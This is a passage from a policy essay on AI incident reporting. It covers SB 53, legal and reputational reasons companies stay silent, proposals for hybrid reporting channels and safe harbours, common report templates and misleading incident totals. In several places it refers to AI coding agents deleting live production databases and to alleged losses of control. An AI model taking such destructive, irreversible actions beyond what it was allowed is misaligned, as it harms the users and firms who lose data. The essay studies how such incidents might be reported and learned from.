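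Lawmakers may also reasonably want to learn from a narrow rule before writing a broad one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But a rule that requires reports only of disasters gathers little evidence about the smaller failures that might precede them.

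These arguments are mostly objections to requiring a detailed report on every small failure. They are weaker against asking a large developer for a quarterly total of blocked deletions, since software could do much of the counting.

### Why companies stay silent when they have a choice

If a company records exactly how its product caused harm, that record may become evidence against it, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, considers this legal risk the main reason companies have not shared incidents as he hoped they would when he began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He expects the problem to get worse as courts begin to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case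 about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the result.

Liability also creates a conflict between a company's engineers and its lawyers. Engineers need a candid, detailed account of the cause to fix the product, but lawyers especially don't want a legal opponent to read such an account. McGregor writes that many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using words like "harm" or "incident". He recommends that company lawyers help turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing liability.

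That might well lead to safer products, but other companies would learn nothing from it. It could also leave a customer who has lost data with less evidence for a claim. McGregor's diagnosis fits the behaviour of AECL, the maker of the Therac-25. AECL told one hospital that it knew of no similar injuries, although a patient elsewhere had already sued it. It is less clear that liability explains most of the silence about deleted databases, because the sums are often too small to justify a lawsuit.

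Reputation is probably a stronger reason in those cases. The agent's maker does not want to advertise that the agent destroys data, and the company that lost the data does not want its customers to know that it had no recent backup. Contracts can also discourage disclosure, because a hosting company may have promised its clients confidentiality, and admitting fault may entitle a client to compensation. Even a company that wants to publish may have to leave out details, as Anthropic did in October when some affected organisations asked it not to name them.

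### Proposals for getting more reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a Georgetown University paper, proposes three reporting channels. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, usually to a government agency or professional body. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to report what they see. Dixon and Frase argue that no single channel is adequate. Voluntary reporting in health care, for instance, missed incidents and produced data that were hard to compare.

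With all three channels, a failure could become known even if the company responsible kept quiet. Railway could have reported the PocketOS deletion voluntarily, and the bookshop's owner could report a loss far too small for SB 53 to cover. Reports from people matter because automated monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. But voluntary reports come from those who choose to submit them, so a rising total would be as ambiguous as it is in the news archives. Someone would also have to identify duplicates, since three people might report the same deletion.

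California already has a narrow channel for the public, who can report critical safety incidents through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires officials to review developers' reports but only permits them to review the public's.

Another approach is to make reporting safer for companies. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, testing and internal use, and trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that protect those who report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. NASA offers pilots a similar arrangement, though it excludes accidents.

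The effect of that protection depends on its scope. If it only stopped a court from using the report as evidence, the company could write candidly and the bookshop could still sue with its own records. Giving the company immunity from any claim over a deletion it had reported would cost the bookshop its compensation so that others could learn. The first version seems much fairer and might be enough to encourage candour. Either could bring in reports of near misses that never reach news archives, but other companies would benefit only if the body receiving the reports also published the lessons. TWA's pilots, for example, never saw United's accurate warning about the approach to Dulles.

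The largest AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't cover a deleted order table, and it is unclear how much the companies use it.

McGregor thinks governments should begin by collecting reports of security incidents. They have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies object less to that than to a public list of the harms their products cause. He supports H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define the kinds of AI incident and explore ways to set up federal reporting. Starting with security may be politically realistic, but it would leave out accidental deletions, and nearly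 all the failures without an attacker in the Agent Incident Registry did real harm.

### Making reports comparable

More reports will not reveal a pattern if each one describes the failure differently. Sidhu and colleagues compare reporting forms from the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown. The Commission's form records the exact product by its number in an EU database, serial or batch number, and software version. It also covers what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving firm conclusions for a later report. The OECD's form collects more detail on how people were using the system and how independently it acted. It also records whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and includes categories such as human error and overreliance.

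Sidhu and colleagues propose their own common template, along with guidelines on what companies should monitor. If every report identified the model in the same way, anyone could sort the reports by model and find losses at unrelated companies that used the same one. The template would need separate fields for each layer of the technology. At PocketOS, three different companies supplied the editor, the model and the storage, so a template with space for only one product would omit two of them.

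A field for the cause is less reliable, because the person who fills it in may have an interest in the answer. Amazon would presumably have put the Kiro outage under human error. Facts that can support several explanations would be more useful, such as which permissions the agent had, which command it ran and whether anyone approved it. The Agent Incident Registry has no information about tool access, so even a short form could add a lot, though people would still need a reason to fill it in.

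Any scheme also has to decide what the reports are for. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and set out seven choices:

- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- which types of incident to include
- whether to include near misses or only actual harm
- how to enforce reporting
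- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other design choices. A state that wants to punish negligence needs named reports and a regulator with legal powers. If it mainly wants to learn about new failures, it may do better with anonymous reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone. Companies could be less candid if one office did both, which is why the FAA asked NASA to run its reporting programme. Wei and Heim's framework can help officials notice such conflicts before they build a system, but they would still need to obtain reports and funding.

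### Reports that nobody investigates, and totals that mislead

Hospitals have shown that an organisation can collect many reports and learn little from them. SB 53 could have a similar weakness. Its incident reports include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Officials might learn from a short statement that an agent destroyed something, but not why it tried to. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that it is unclear what consequences these reports will have.

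Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and would specify which data developers must keep. The data requirement is especially important for deletions, since a developer may erase its logs after 30 days. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it, and follow-up checks that companies have made the repairs they promised.

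Investigators could not examine every lost database, but a sample would be enough. If reports on a common form showed 40 deletions involving the same model, investigators could choose five with good logs, rerun the model in each situation and look for a shared pattern in its behavior. Finding none would also be useful, because it would support the companies that had blamed local causes. Investigators would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to use the model, which a reporting duty does not automatically give them.

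Published totals can mislead in either direction. California's first summary could truthfully report no critical safety incidents in 2026, even though OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control. Readers might take the zero as evidence of safety, when it would only mean that no incident met the reporting threshold. A broader scheme could cause needless alarm. If one model had 40 unwanted deletions in 2 million sessions and another had 20 in 200,000, a list of incidents would make the first look twice as bad, although the second failed five times as often per session.

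To prevent this, developers could report how many sessions allowed their agents to delete live data and how many deletions users later reported as unwanted. These counts would still miss losses that nobody reported, and developers would sometimes need figures from the hosting company. Dixon and Frase recommend exploring automated data collection, which could supply some of these figures without anyone writing a report.
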